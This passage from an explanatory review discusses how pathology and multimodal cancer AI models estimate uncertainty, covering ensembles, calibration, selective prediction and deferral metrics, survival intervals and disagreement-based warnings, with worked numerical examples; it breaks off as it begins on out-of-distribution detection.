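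An ensemble offers a way to separate them. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, use the standard formulas for K networks:

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

data uncertainty = (1/K) Σ_k H(p⁽ᵏ⁾)

model uncertainty = total − data

Here p⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the probabilities from network k, and p̄ is the average across networks. Suppose two networks each give a tumour a 0.50 chance of being adenocarcinoma. The total uncertainty is 0.693, and all of it is data uncertainty. For another tumour, one network gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average and total are unchanged, but each network's probability is close to 0 or 1, so data uncertainty is only 0.056 and model uncertainty is 0.637.

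The first tumour needs a different test. For lung tumours that look unclear, guidelines recommend staining for the proteins p40 and TTF-1. The second tumour needs a pathologist's review now and, later, a model trained on more cases like it.

This separation depends on the networks making different mistakes. If both networks learned to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour, they may both give the wrong answer with 0.99 confidence, and both kinds of uncertainty will then be close to zero. Networks that share one foundation model also can't show the uncertainty that comes from choosing that model, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Foundation Models Disagree*.

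### How to judge a confidence score

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients and gets 10 wrong. The hospital defers the 20 cases where the model is least confident to a pathologist, and 6 of the errors are among them. That leaves 4 silent failures in the other 80 cases, an error rate of 5%. Deferring 20 cases at random would catch only 2 errors on average and leave 8 in 80, or 10%. Using the model's confidence to choose the cases therefore halves the error rate, though the pathologist also has to reread 14 cases the model had right.

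Plotting the results for every cut-off gives a curve of error against the share of predictions kept. The table continues the example with invented numbers.

| Share kept | Errors left with this score | With random deferral | With a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 90% | 7 (7.8%) | 9 (10%) | 0 |
| 80% | 4 (5%) | 8 (10%) | 0 |
| 60% | 2 (3.3%) | 6 (10%) | 0 |

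AURC, defined earlier, is the average height of this curve. It is convenient, but it combines how often the model is wrong with how well its confidence scores identify the errors. For example, a model that is wrong for 5% of patients and has useless confidence scores gets an AURC of 5%, and so does a model that is wrong for 30% of patients but gives every error a lower confidence score than every correct answer.

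Excess AURC removes most of this problem by subtracting the best AURC that a model with the same accuracy could reach. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the ideal curve in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. If *a* is the model's accuracy on all cases and *c* is the share kept, the highest possible accuracy on the kept cases is 1 when *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. The first model's excess AURC is 4.9 percentage points and the second's is zero.

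AURC also gives a lot of weight to results where few cases are kept and one confident error can dominate the error rate. A newer measure, AUGRC, corrects for this by multiplying the error rate by the share of cases kept. In the example, at 80% kept, this gives 5% × 0.8 = 4%, or 4 silent failures per 100 patients, which is probably the figure a hospital cares about most.

A different summary is the error AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence separates correct from wrong predictions no better than chance, and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

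Real models always fall short of the ideal curve, and Rabanser and Papernot list five reasons: some cases are truly ambiguous, the model may be too simple for the task, the confidence score may rank cases in the wrong order, a small test set makes the curve imprecise, and poor training or a change in the data adds further errors. A better confidence score directly fixes only the ranking.

Calibration needs its own measure. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

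ECE = Σ_m (n_m/N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose 60 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and 54 are right (90%), while another 40 have an average confidence of 70% and 24 are right (60%). The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

A model that has learned almost nothing can still have a low calibration error. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested simple classifiers built on eight foundation models, using tissue tiles from six datasets. When given only 1% of the training labels for a breast dataset, the classifier built on CLIP, a model for everyday images, put 92% of the test tiles in one class. It had the lowest AUROC of the eight but the best calibration after rescaling.

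### Why training pushes probabilities towards certainty

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it after the network has classified every training patient correctly.

With two classes, a network computes a raw score z and converts it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is 2 for a patient the network classifies correctly, p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Doubling z raises p to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02, so training favours the larger score even though the diagnosis is the same and the network has learned nothing new about tumours. The same weights also produce larger scores for new patients, including those the network misclassifies, so a wrong diagnosis that would have had a probability of 0.88 gets 0.98 instead.

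Overconfidence is common in deep networks but not universal. The classifiers were underconfident in 252 of Koyun's 288 comparisons. They were logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, which works against the growth just described. Changing the strength of the penalty hardly affected which foundation models had the best AUROC, but it almost completely changed their calibration ranking. Calibration therefore depends on the whole pipeline, and a hospital can't look it up for a foundation model alone.

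### What recalibration can and cannot repair

The most common fix is temperature scaling. After training, the developer divides all raw scores by one number, the temperature T, chosen so that the probabilities best fit a separate set of patients. With T = 2, a raw score of 4 becomes 2, and the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88.

Temperature scaling can make stated confidence much more accurate. But in a two-class problem it leaves patients in the same order of confidence, because it divides every score by the same number. In the deferral example, the 20 patients with the lowest confidence would be the same, and so would the 4 remaining errors. Temperature scaling does change how many patients fall below a fixed cut-off such as 80%, so a hospital has to set its cut-off again.

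With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change the order of patients by confidence. Suppose the raw scores are 3, 2 and −10 for one patient and 3, 1 and 1 for another. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the model is more confident about the second patient. At T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.58, so it is more confident about the first. Whether such a swap helps flag errors is mostly luck, since the temperature was chosen for a different purpose.

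*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) states that, in general, recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't bring a model closer to the ideal curve. In experiments on images and text, Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods that used richer information about each case, such as the network's internal features, improved the order much.

Recalibration can also fail to improve calibration. Temperature scaling did not reduce the calibration error in 49 of Koyun's 288 comparisons. A temperature chosen on one dataset worsened calibration on another when the classifier itself transferred poorly.

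Adding training labels from the original dataset could also worsen calibration on a new one. This happened in 86–88% of cases where AUROC on the new dataset was below about 0.85, but in only 1–8% where it was higher. The bad transfers were mostly between different tasks, such as from colon polyps to lymph nodes. Extra labels generally helped in transfers between five hospitals that shared one task, a situation closer to what a cancer centre would face.

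### Results on cancer slides

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, showed that deferral can work well on slides from outside the training data. They trained networks on 941 TCGA slides to tell lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, and passed each tile through a network 30 times with dropout. They used the standard deviation of the 30 predictions as the tile's uncertainty. They then discarded uncertain tiles and averaged the uncertainty of the rest to get the slide's uncertainty.

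They chose the cut-offs that maximised Youden's index, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Sensitivity here is the share of errors that the cut-off flags, and specificity is the share of correct predictions that it lets through. The deferral example has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.84, so J is 0.44. They set the cut-offs using only training data. Several earlier studies used the test data's uncertainties to choose theirs, which makes results look better than a hospital could achieve.

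On 416 patients from another collection, an ordinary network was right 85.3% of the time. The dropout version was right for 97.5% of the patients it marked as high-confidence, so about one in 40 of its confident answers was still wrong. It deferred roughly a quarter of cases for this task. On 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic, accuracy rose from 94.1% to 100%.

When one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the data, the confident predictions were no better than the rest. The largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer, so either the imbalance or the small number of slides could explain this. The team also ran the network on 4,015 tumours that were neither of the two types. It marked 78.5% as low-confidence but confidently misdiagnosed the other 862.

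DICE, which Tchokponhoue and colleagues released in June 2026, replaces the dropout runs with five pathology foundation models. Each model has its own classifier, and the confidence score is the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities. The classifiers train together, with one penalty for differences in their predictions and another for differences in their summaries of a slide.

The team's largest test used PANDA, a collection of about 10,000 prostate biopsies with six possible grades. DICE had an F1 score of 76.6%, compared with 72.8% for the best single foundation model and 73.8% for an ordinary deep ensemble. Its average cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors heavily, was 0.489, compared with 0.580 for the single model and 0.538 for the ensemble. As the team deferred more of the uncertain slides, the error rate among the rest fell steadily.

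DICE also separated right from wrong predictions better than the other methods, with a Cliff's delta of 0.65. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random error has higher entropy than a random correct prediction, minus the chance of the reverse. The equivalent error AUROC of about 0.83 is useful, but in roughly one in six such pairs, the wrong grade looks more certain than the correct one. The PANDA test slides also came from the same two hospitals as the training slides.

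Results were weaker on CAMELYON17, a set of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. The full version of DICE had an F1 score of 77.2%, below the 80.6% of one foundation model used alone, although scores varied a lot between training runs. A version without the second penalty was best at separating errors from correct predictions, but its Cliff's delta was only 0.40, equivalent to an error AUROC of 0.70. The same version reached 0.66 when trained on a related lymph-node collection, CAMELYON16, and tested on CAMELYON17. A cut-off chosen on validation slides improved the F1 score on CAMELYON17's test slides for both versions of DICE, but no longer did so for dropout and the other standard methods.

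There is some tension in the design. The team proves that model uncertainty can't exceed a fixed multiple of the training penalty for disagreement:

model uncertainty ≤ [(K − 1)/K²] × penalty

With five networks, the multiple is 0.16. Training therefore lowers the measured uncertainty whether or not the networks have learned more about the tissue. They may only have learned to make the same mistakes. Tchokponhoue and colleagues acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates, which fits the CAMELYON17 result, where separation was better without the second penalty. DICE also takes 345 seconds per slide, compared with 153 for a single foundation model.

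### When deferral misses the rare condition

None of these cancer models was multimodal. The closest evidence on combined inputs comes from intensive care. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, March 2026) tested models that use chest X-rays and hospital records to detect 25 conditions.

The main fused model had an average AUROC of 0.739, clearly better than records alone (0.681) or X-rays alone (0.654). Its calibration error was slightly worse than with records alone (2.1 percentage points versus 1.4). The team then deferred the patients whose predictions had the highest entropy, and averaged the AUROC for the remaining patients over all the shares kept. If deferral worked, this selective AUROC should have been higher than 0.739, but it was 0.705.

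The effect of deferral varied widely between conditions. For fluid and electrolyte disorders, which 45% of the training patients had, AUROC rose from 0.718 to 0.755 with deferral. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke and affected 8% of the training patients, it fell from 0.856 to 0.560.

Deferring a model's most uncertain cases can lower its AUROC on the rest, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have had a stroke. The model gives 50 of them a score of 0.45 and the other 30 a score of 0.03, the same as the 920 patients without a stroke. AUROC is 0.81, because the 50 strokes score higher than every patient without one. Those 50 are also the most uncertain cases, so the hospital defers them. Among the 950 patients left, the model confidently misses all 30 strokes, and AUROC drops to 0.50 because every patient has the same score.

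But deferral still helped here. With a threshold of 0.50, the model would have missed all 80 strokes, and a doctor now reviews 50 of them. The error rate falls from 8% to 3.2%, even though AUROC drops sharply. A lower selective AUROC shows that the model can't rank the patients it keeps and that the hospital shouldn't treat them as safe, but it doesn't prove that deferral harmed patients.

Lechuga López and colleagues blame class-dependent miscalibration, meaning that probabilities are much less accurate for patients who have a condition than for those who don't. For upper respiratory disease, the fused model's overall calibration error was only 0.7 points, but 92 points among patients with the disease and 5.5 among the others. Conditions with greater class-dependent miscalibration also tended to do worse under deferral.

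The 92-point error is for patients who all have the disease, so it could be zero only if the model gave every one of them a score of 100%. About 6% of the training patients had the disease. A model that gave every patient a score of 6% would be well calibrated overall, but its error would be 94 points among patients with the disease and 6 among the rest, which is close to the published figures. The team calls the problem overconfidence, but for this condition it looks more like an inability to tell who is ill. The practical result is the same, because a sick patient with a score of 6% is confidently classified as healthy.

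Temperature scaling left the selective AUROC at 0.705, as expected for yes-or-no predictions. Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised it to 0.764 but more than doubled the overall calibration error, to 4.9 points. The gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. Still, they suggest that a developer who minimised only the overall calibration error could pick the worse model for deferral.

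The study used one dataset, so it can't show how often cancer models fail in this way. But a rare tumour subtype or mutation creates the same conditions, and Dolezal and colleagues saw no benefit with a ten-to-one imbalance, which is consistent with this kind of failure. A developer can check for it by counting the missed cases in each class among the predictions the model keeps.

### Why survival predictions are harder to check

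Researchers can count the diagnostic errors that deferral catches because each diagnosis is right or wrong, but they usually can't score a single survival prediction that way. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of living five years and she dies after three, the prediction may still have been good, since three in ten such patients should die within five years. Researchers can show that the model was wrong only by checking a group of patients. If only 45 of 100 patients with that prediction are alive after five years, the model was too optimistic.

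Much of the uncertainty about survival would also remain if the model deferred to a pathologist. A model may use all the prognostic information in a slide and still give a patient a 50% chance of survival. A pathologist looking at the same slide won't know whether the patient will live either.

Censoring adds to the difficulty, because a five-year prediction can't be checked for a patient who was last seen alive at two years. Leaving such patients out would bias the result. Suppose 30 of 100 patients die within five years, 30 are alive at five years and 40 drop out earlier while still alive. Ignoring the 40 gives a survival rate of 50%, which is too low if their prospects were similar to everyone else's, because it leaves out the time they are known to have survived.

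The Brier score corrects for this with weights. At time t it is

BS(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [Sᵢ(t)² × dᵢ/G(Tᵢ) + (1 − Sᵢ(t))² × aᵢ/G(t)]

Here Sᵢ(t) is the predicted chance that patient i survives beyond time t, and Tᵢ is when she died or was last seen. The term dᵢ is 1 if she died by time t and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is 1 if she was still under observation and alive after t and 0 otherwise. G is the probability of still being under observation at a given time. If only half the patients remain under observation at five years, each patient seen alive after that time counts double. This weighting works if patients drop out for reasons unrelated to their health. Averaging over time gives the integrated Brier score, and lower is better.

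*DPsurv* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few slide models built to estimate the uncertainty in their survival predictions. It sorts a slide's tiles into 16 tissue patterns, such as dense tumour or dead tissue. For each pattern, it predicts the same three numbers that EMMS predicts for each input: the logarithm of the survival time (μ), its variance (σ²) and the strength of the evidence (h). It then averages the predictions, weighted by how much of the slide each pattern covers.

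The output is a lower and an upper survival curve instead of a single one. For one tissue pattern, the gap between them at time t is

gap(t) = [1/√(1 + hσ²)] × exp[−h(log t − μ)² / (2(1 + hσ²))]

Suppose the model predicts a typical survival of 36 months and σ² is 1. At 36 months the exponential equals one, so the gap depends only on the evidence. With h = 99, the gap is 0.10 and the predicted chance of being alive ranges from 45% to 55%. With h = 3, the gap is 0.50 and the range is 25% to 75%. With no evidence, the range is 0% to 100%. The midpoint is 50% in all three cases, so reporting only the midpoint would hide the difference.

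In cross-validation on five TCGA cancers, with each hospital's patients kept together, DPsurv had an average C-index of 0.704, compared with 0.674 for the next best method. DPsurv's integrated Brier score was 0.310, compared with 0.538 for the best competitor on that measure.

DPsurv's Brier scores are less impressive than its lead over the other methods suggests, because the other methods' probabilities were very poor. A model that gave every patient a 50% chance at all times would score about 0.25. DPsurv did better than that in breast cancer (0.199), about the same in endometrial cancer (0.251) and worse in kidney, lung and bladder cancer (0.310 to 0.410). The score also depends heavily on how far the developer chooses to make the final prediction lean towards the lower curve. In a separate test on kidney cancer, leaning almost entirely towards the lower curve instead of the upper one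 improved the score from 0.440 to 0.162, while the C-index barely changed.

Xing, Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model's intervals contained the actual survival times as often as they should. Intervals that accounted for the strength of the evidence came closer to the target rate than those that ignored it. They were usually slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. But the check covered only patients whose deaths were recorded. These patients tend to have shorter survival than the rest, so the intervals could still be wrong for people who live a long time.

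As with EMMS, the team did not test whether predictions with a wide gap, which indicates weak evidence, are less accurate than the others. A fair test would compare patients with the same predicted survival. Suppose the model gives 200 patients a 50% chance of living three years, and half of them have a narrow gap and half a wide one. If 51 patients in the narrow-gap group survive but only 35 in the wide-gap group do, the gap is a useful warning. If about 50 survive in each group, a wide gap does not indicate a less accurate prediction.

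## Is disagreement between models or inputs a better warning?

Checking a model's consistency across repeated runs can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Suppose a foundation model gives an unusual adenocarcinoma almost the same embedding as a squamous cell carcinoma. A classifier built on it can run 30 times with dropout and return the same confident wrong answer each time. A prediction from another foundation model applied to the same slide, or from another modality such as gene data, may not share the mistake.

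### Five foundation models, one slide

Shen and colleagues built CALIFUSE, released in November 2026, to turn disagreement between pathology foundation models into a confidence score. It uses CONCH v1.5, GigaPath, H-optimus-0, UNI and Virchow2. The team trains a separate classifier for each model on the same labelled slides. Each classifier outputs class probabilities for the whole slide and for each of K parts of it, called chunks. CALIFUSE calculates its score from these probabilities without further training.

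It first finds the class that most of the models favour, then combines their slide-level probabilities into a single set, q:

- If all five agree, q is the output of the most confident model.
- If only some agree, q is the average of the two most confident models in the majority.
- If no two agree, q is the average of all five.

The decision score is high when q is concentrated on one class:

s_dec = 1 − H(q)/log C

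where H is entropy and C is the number of classes. An evidence score then compares the chunks:

JS = H(p̄) − (1/FK) Σ_f Σ_k H(p_{f,k})

s_evi = 1 − JS/log C

Here F is the number of models, p_{f,k} holds the probabilities that model f gives for chunk k, and p̄ is their average over all models and chunks. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when every model gives the same probabilities for every chunk. It uses the same subtraction as an ensemble's model uncertainty, which is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty. Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that this model uncertainty is the divergence between the networks' predictions for the whole slide.

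The final confidence is a weighted average, with λ set to 0.5:

s = (1 − λ) s_dec + λ s_evi

Suppose all five models give one patient's lung tumour a 0.90 chance of being adenocarcinoma in every chunk, while for a second patient three models give 0.90 and two give 0.10. The decision score is 0.53 for both patients, because CALIFUSE leaves the two models that give 0.10 out of q. The evidence score is 1.00 for the first patient and 0.49 for the second, which accounts for the entire difference in their final confidence (0.77 and 0.51).

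Shen and colleagues caution that this divergence reflects more than disagreement between models. It averages over every pairing of model and chunk, so it also rises when one slide contains different kinds of tissue. Suppose all five models give 0.90 for half of a third patient's chunks and 0.10 for the other half. The evidence score is 0.47, slightly lower than the second patient's, even though the models agree about every chunk. A mixed slide may well deserve a warning, but not because the models disagree. Comparing the models on each chunk and then averaging the results would isolate their disagreement.

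### Better ranking, but against a weak rival

The team tested CALIFUSE on seven slide-only tasks. Five come from TCGA and two from EBRAINS, a brain tumour atlas, where the models sorted tumours into either 11 or 30 categories. The table gives AURC and calibration error in percent, and lower is better for both. "Best single" is the foundation model that did best on that measure in the test itself, so it is a fairly tough comparison.

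| Task | AURC, best single | AURC, naive ensemble | AURC, CALIFUSE | Calibration error, best single | Calibration error, naive ensemble | Calibration error, CALIFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative breast cancer | 10.4 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Bladder tumour growth pattern | 26.2 | 27.5 | 20.1 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 8.4 |
| Kidney cancer type | 3.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
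| Sarcoma type | 34.0 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 33.5 | 17.5 |
| Glioma molecular group | 11.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 15.5 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Brain tumours, 11 categories | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Brain tumours, 30 categories | 16.6 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 20.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |

CALIFUSE had the lowest AURC on every task, even with only three or four foundation models instead of five. Its accuracy was about the same as the naive ensemble's, so the improvement comes from ranking errors better. It was also the best calibrated on every task except kidney cancer, where the gap was smaller than the variation between test folds and CALIFUSE was ahead with three or four models. A hospital may not need all five models. With three, AURC was 11.3% on the 30 brain tumour categories and 23.7% on sarcoma, where it was lower than with five.

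The warning is much more useful for some tasks than others. The error AUROC was 0.88 for the 11 brain tumour categories but only 0.58 for bladder tumours, where a pathologist who reread the low-confidence slides would find only slightly more errors than one who reread slides at random.

The naive ensemble is a weak baseline because it averages the five models' separate confidence scores. If each score is the model's top probability, the second patient in the example gets 0.90, the same as the first, even though the models disagree. An ordinary ensemble would average the probabilities first, which gives 0.58 and high entropy. Tchokponhoue and colleagues use that entropy score in DICE, but Shen and colleagues did not compare CALIFUSE with it. They also tested how λ affects calibration, but not how it affects AURC. It is therefore unclear how much of CALIFUSE's better ranking comes from measuring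 disagreement and how much from a better way of pooling five models.

The good calibration is also partly luck, because the formula does not guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.77 are right 77% of the time. The team suggests adding a step such as temperature scaling when a clinic needs calibrated probabilities.

### When the fused prediction is less sure than one input

In a multimodal model, the fused prediction can also be compared with what each input would predict alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, using no patient data, in networks that recognise human actions such as eating or running. (This is not the Liu team that studied triple-negative breast cancer.) The inputs were video, optical flow (the motion between frames) and, in some tests, audio.

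Each input had its own classifier alongside the fused one. The team calls it confidence degradation when the fused classifier's top probability is lower than that of at least one single-input classifier. On four datasets with video and optical flow, this happened more often with wrong predictions than with correct ones, by 22, 23, 32 and 52 percentage points.

Even with gaps this large, the drop can be a poor flag for errors. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the drop occurs in 70% of the errors and 40% of the correct predictions. A reviewer who checked every case with a drop would read 445 cases to find 105 errors and would miss the other 45. The drop may also add little new information, because low fused confidence is already a sign of error and makes a drop more likely. The drop is only worth monitoring if it predicts errors among cases with the same fused confidence,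 which Liu and colleagues did not test.

Instead, they trained the network to avoid the drop. Their method, ACR, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = ½ [max(0, c₁ − c) + max(0, c₂ − c)]

where c is the fused confidence and c₁ and c₂ are the confidences of the two inputs. If video gives 0.90, optical flow 0.55 and the fused prediction 0.60, the penalty is 0.15. The network can reduce it by raising the fused confidence or by lowering the video's. If the fused prediction is wrong, the usual cross-entropy loss discourages the first option, so training tends to make the overconfident input less sure.

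ACR also simulates conflict between inputs. It swaps a run of 32 to 256 numbers between the video and optical flow embeddings of the same clip, and moves part of the training label to an extra "outlier" class. For example, swapping 128 numbers turns a label of 100% "running" into 50% "running" and 50% "outlier". This teaches the network to lower its confidence when the inputs conflict.

On one dataset, HMDB51, AURC was 3.0% with ordinary training, 2.4% with the penalty, 2.5% with the swaps and 2.0% with both. Setting random numbers to zero instead of swapping them gave 2.3%. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require realistic conflict. At a cut-off that kept 95% of the correct predictions, 42% of the errors still passed, down from 52% with ordinary training.

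Training a model to avoid the drop could remove a useful flag, but the results suggest that the fused confidence then provides some of the same warning, which an ordinary threshold can use. With the penalty, average confidence on HMDB51 errors fell from 0.80 to 0.63, while on correct predictions it rose from 0.95 to 0.96. On another dataset, EPIC-Kitchens, confidence on errors fell only from 0.73 to 0.69. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the drop still occurs after training, or whether it would catch errors that the fused confidence misses. A developer who wants to monitor the drop should therefore test it again after adding the penalty.

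The theory behind the penalty also holds only on average, not for every patient. Liu and colleagues call the drop in confidence theoretically inconsistent because an extra input can't increase uncertainty, but for some patients it can. Suppose 100 patients have slides that look the same, and 90 of them relapse. A gene test is positive in 80 patients, of whom 78 relapse, and negative in 20, of whom 12 relapse. The test reduces uncertainty overall, but for the 20 patients with a negative result, the chance of relapse falls from 90% to 60%. A good model should become less confident about those patients, but the penalty discourages this.

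A detector can also learn from a model's past mistakes without a second view. In *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification*, Bonnier (2025) trained decision trees on validation cases with known answers to predict from the fused embedding whether a classifier would be wrong. On data that combined tables with text, such as wine reviews, this worked better than an ordinary ensemble in most comparisons, usually by a small margin. However, the method can only recognise the kinds of error that occurred in the validation data.

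### Do conflicting inputs mark errors in cancer?

No published cancer study appears to have tested whether disagreement between a patient's slide and gene data identifies wrong predictions. The closest test compares two descriptions of the same CT scan. Liang, Bhattacharjee and Campbell (2026), in *Beyond Gate Weights*, studied a model that separates clear cell kidney cancer from other types. One branch processes the image, and the other uses 73 radiomics features, which are measurements of the tumour's shape, brightness and texture. The model's raw score is a sum:

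z = C_img + C_rad + b

where C_img comes from the image branch, C_rad directly from the radiomics branch, and b is a constant. The branches conflict when C_img and C_rad have opposite signs.

Among 60 test patients, the model was wrong for 6 of the 17 with a conflict (35%) and 11 of the 43 without one (26%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Reviewing the 17 patients with a conflict would have caught 6 of the model's 17 errors, while reviewing 17 random patients would have caught about 5. In 41 outside patients, the error rates were almost equal, at 29% with a conflict and 26% without one.

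This is weak evidence against the idea, though, because the radiomics term was a poor check on the other term. Its AUROC was 0.519, close to chance, and in half of the conflicts it made up about 4% or less of the two terms' combined size. A test with two strong inputs and many more errors could give a different result.

*Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction* found that its best model for predicting death within a year in lung cancer combined clinical data, scan measurements and RNA. In 20 of 77 patients, the RNA data weighed against the final prediction, which was right for 14 of them and wrong for 6. Reversing the prediction in all 20 would therefore have added more errors than it fixed. The conflict would still be a useful warning if the 30% error rate among these patients were clearly higher than the rate among the other 57.

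Another lung cancer study, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, describes individual patients whose PET scan and blood markers conflicted. The model listed both "responder" and "non-responder" as possible answers instead of giving only the wrong one. A doctor would want this behaviour, but selected examples can't show how often it happens.

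The most positive cancer result is for outlining tumours on scans. *EnTrust* (Mahapatra, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that maps where inputs contradict each other and uses that map, along with entropy and other signals, to estimate confidence at each point of the scan. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.89 for brain tumours on four types of MRI image, compared with 0.81 for an ensemble of five networks. For head and neck tumours on CT and PET, it was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the ensemble.

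These figures describe points in an image, not patients. Outlining errors tend to occur along a tumour's edge, where any sensible method would be uncertain, and most of a scan lies far from that edge. Mahapatra and colleagues acknowledge that doctors still need to test whether the maps help beyond marking the expected uncertainty at boundaries.

Some models put conflict directly into the fusion formula. *An Uncertainty-Aware Dynamic Decision Framework for Progressive Multi-Omics Integration in Classification Tasks* (2025) does this for several kinds of molecular data, using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that allows each input to leave some belief unassigned. The conflict between two inputs is

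C = Σ_{i≠j} B¹ᵢ B²ⱼ

where B¹ᵢ is the first input's belief in class i and B²ⱼ is the second's belief in class j. Suppose one input assigns 0.8 to class A, 0.1 to class B and leaves 0.1 unassigned, while the other assigns 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65. If both inputs favoured A, it would be 0.16.

The standard combination rule then gives each class a belief of 0.49, which correctly reflects that the answer is unclear. But the unassigned belief, which such models often output as their uncertainty, falls to 0.03, lower than for either input alone. A monitor based only on this number would miss the conflict, so the software should report C as well.

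### Why inputs can rightly disagree

Slides and gene data measure different biology, so they don't have to agree. A tumour can look slow-growing under the microscope and still carry a mutation that makes relapse likely. A good fused model combines both findings and may give the right answer, but a monitor for disagreement flags the patient anyway.

*From discordance to clinical decision support* similarly argues that when scans and ctDNA (fragments of tumour DNA in the blood) disagree, doctors should treat the mismatch as a "structured state of uncertainty" and not automatically as a sign that treatment has failed. The meaning of a mismatch depends on its timing and direction, whether it persists, and whether the tests were reliable.

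Disagreement also means little when one input is much weaker than the other. *CheXFuse* (Raju, Siddappa and colleagues, 2026) combined chest X-rays with radiology reports to separate normal from abnormal cases, not to detect cancer specifically. The image model alone was right about 70% of the time and the text model about 95%, even after the team hid many of the most telling phrases in the reports. Across three training runs, each tested on 211 patients, the two models disagreed in 169 of 633 predictions. The fused model made about 28 errors in total, but only 7 were in cases where the two models disagreed. Reviewing every disagreement would have meant rereading 27% of the cases to catch 25% of the errors, no better than choosing cases at random. Most disagreements were mistakes by the image model that the fused model had already corrected.

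### Why models can agree and still be wrong

A monitor that flags disagreement between models can't catch an error that all of them make. Suppose five models each misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 slides. If all five give the same wrong diagnosis on 60 slides, the monitor can catch at most 40 of each model's errors. A developer can measure this limit by counting the test cases on which all the models give the same wrong answer.

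Classifiers built on different foundation models can still make the same mistakes. CALIFUSE's five classifiers learn from the same labelled slides, so they share any wrong labels and any gaps in the tumour types covered. As described earlier, pathology foundation models also tend to encode which hospital a slide came from, which gives classifiers built on them the same shortcut.

Adding another modality doesn't necessarily solve this, because gene data can also carry traces of the hospital. In the earlier two-hospital example, a slide model and a gene model that had both learned to recognise the hospital would give the same wrongly low score to the 20 patients at hospital B who have the mutation. A doctor might reasonably take this agreement as confirmation.

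*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) proposes a method called DECAT to tell these situations apart. For each task and modality, it classifies a model's signal as supported by other modalities, specific to one modality, spurious or absent. Signs of immune cells in a tumour, for example, can appear in tissue, gene activity and proteins, so disagreement about them would be more surprising than disagreement about something only a gene test can detect. A spurious signal can carry over to new groups of patients but becomes unstable when the mix of patients changes. The classification applies to a whole task, so it can help a developer decide where disagreement is worth monitoring, but it doesn't flag individual patients.

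The existing tests of CALIFUSE can't show how much shared hospital shortcuts matter. In the five TCGA tasks, the team kept each patient's slides in one fold, but not each hospital's. Repeating the tests with whole hospitals left out would show whether the five models start to disagree when the shortcut fails or keep making the same confident mistakes.

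## Can a model recognise a case it was never trained for?

A classifier cannot name a tumour type that is missing from the labelled slides it was trained on, and several classifiers trained on those slides may agree on the same wrong diagnosis. Catching such a case requires out-of-distribution detection, which scores how much a patient's data differ from the training data.

### Why a classifier always picks a known class

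Suppose a network has learned to tell lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. It computes a raw score for each type and converts the two into probabilities that add up to one, with no output for "neither". If the raw scores are 5 and 2, adenocarcinoma gets a probability of 0.95. Suppose the network then receives a melanoma that has spread to the lung, and the raw scores are −3 and −6. Both are low because the tissue looks like neither cancer, but adenocarcinoma gets 0.95 again because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores.

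Ordinary uncertainty scores catch only some of these cases. Dolezal and colleagues' lung network, for example, made confident mistakes on other tumour types. Developers could add a class for everything else, but they can't collect examples of every disease and defect a hospital might encounter.

### Three reasons a slide can look unfamiliar

An unfamiliar slide may show a disease that was absent from the model's training data, so the model's answer is useless and a pathologist has to make the diagnosis. It may be blurred, folded or marked with ink, and a new scan or section may solve the problem. Or it may show a familiar cancer from a hospital that uses a different stain or scanner, and the model's answer may still be good.

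A single novelty score can't distinguish these situations. Pathology embeddings also strongly reflect which hospital a slide came from, so a detector that uses them could flag most slides from a new hospital, whatever disease they show.

### How detectors measure novelty

Distance-based detectors compare a slide's embedding with those of the training slides. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

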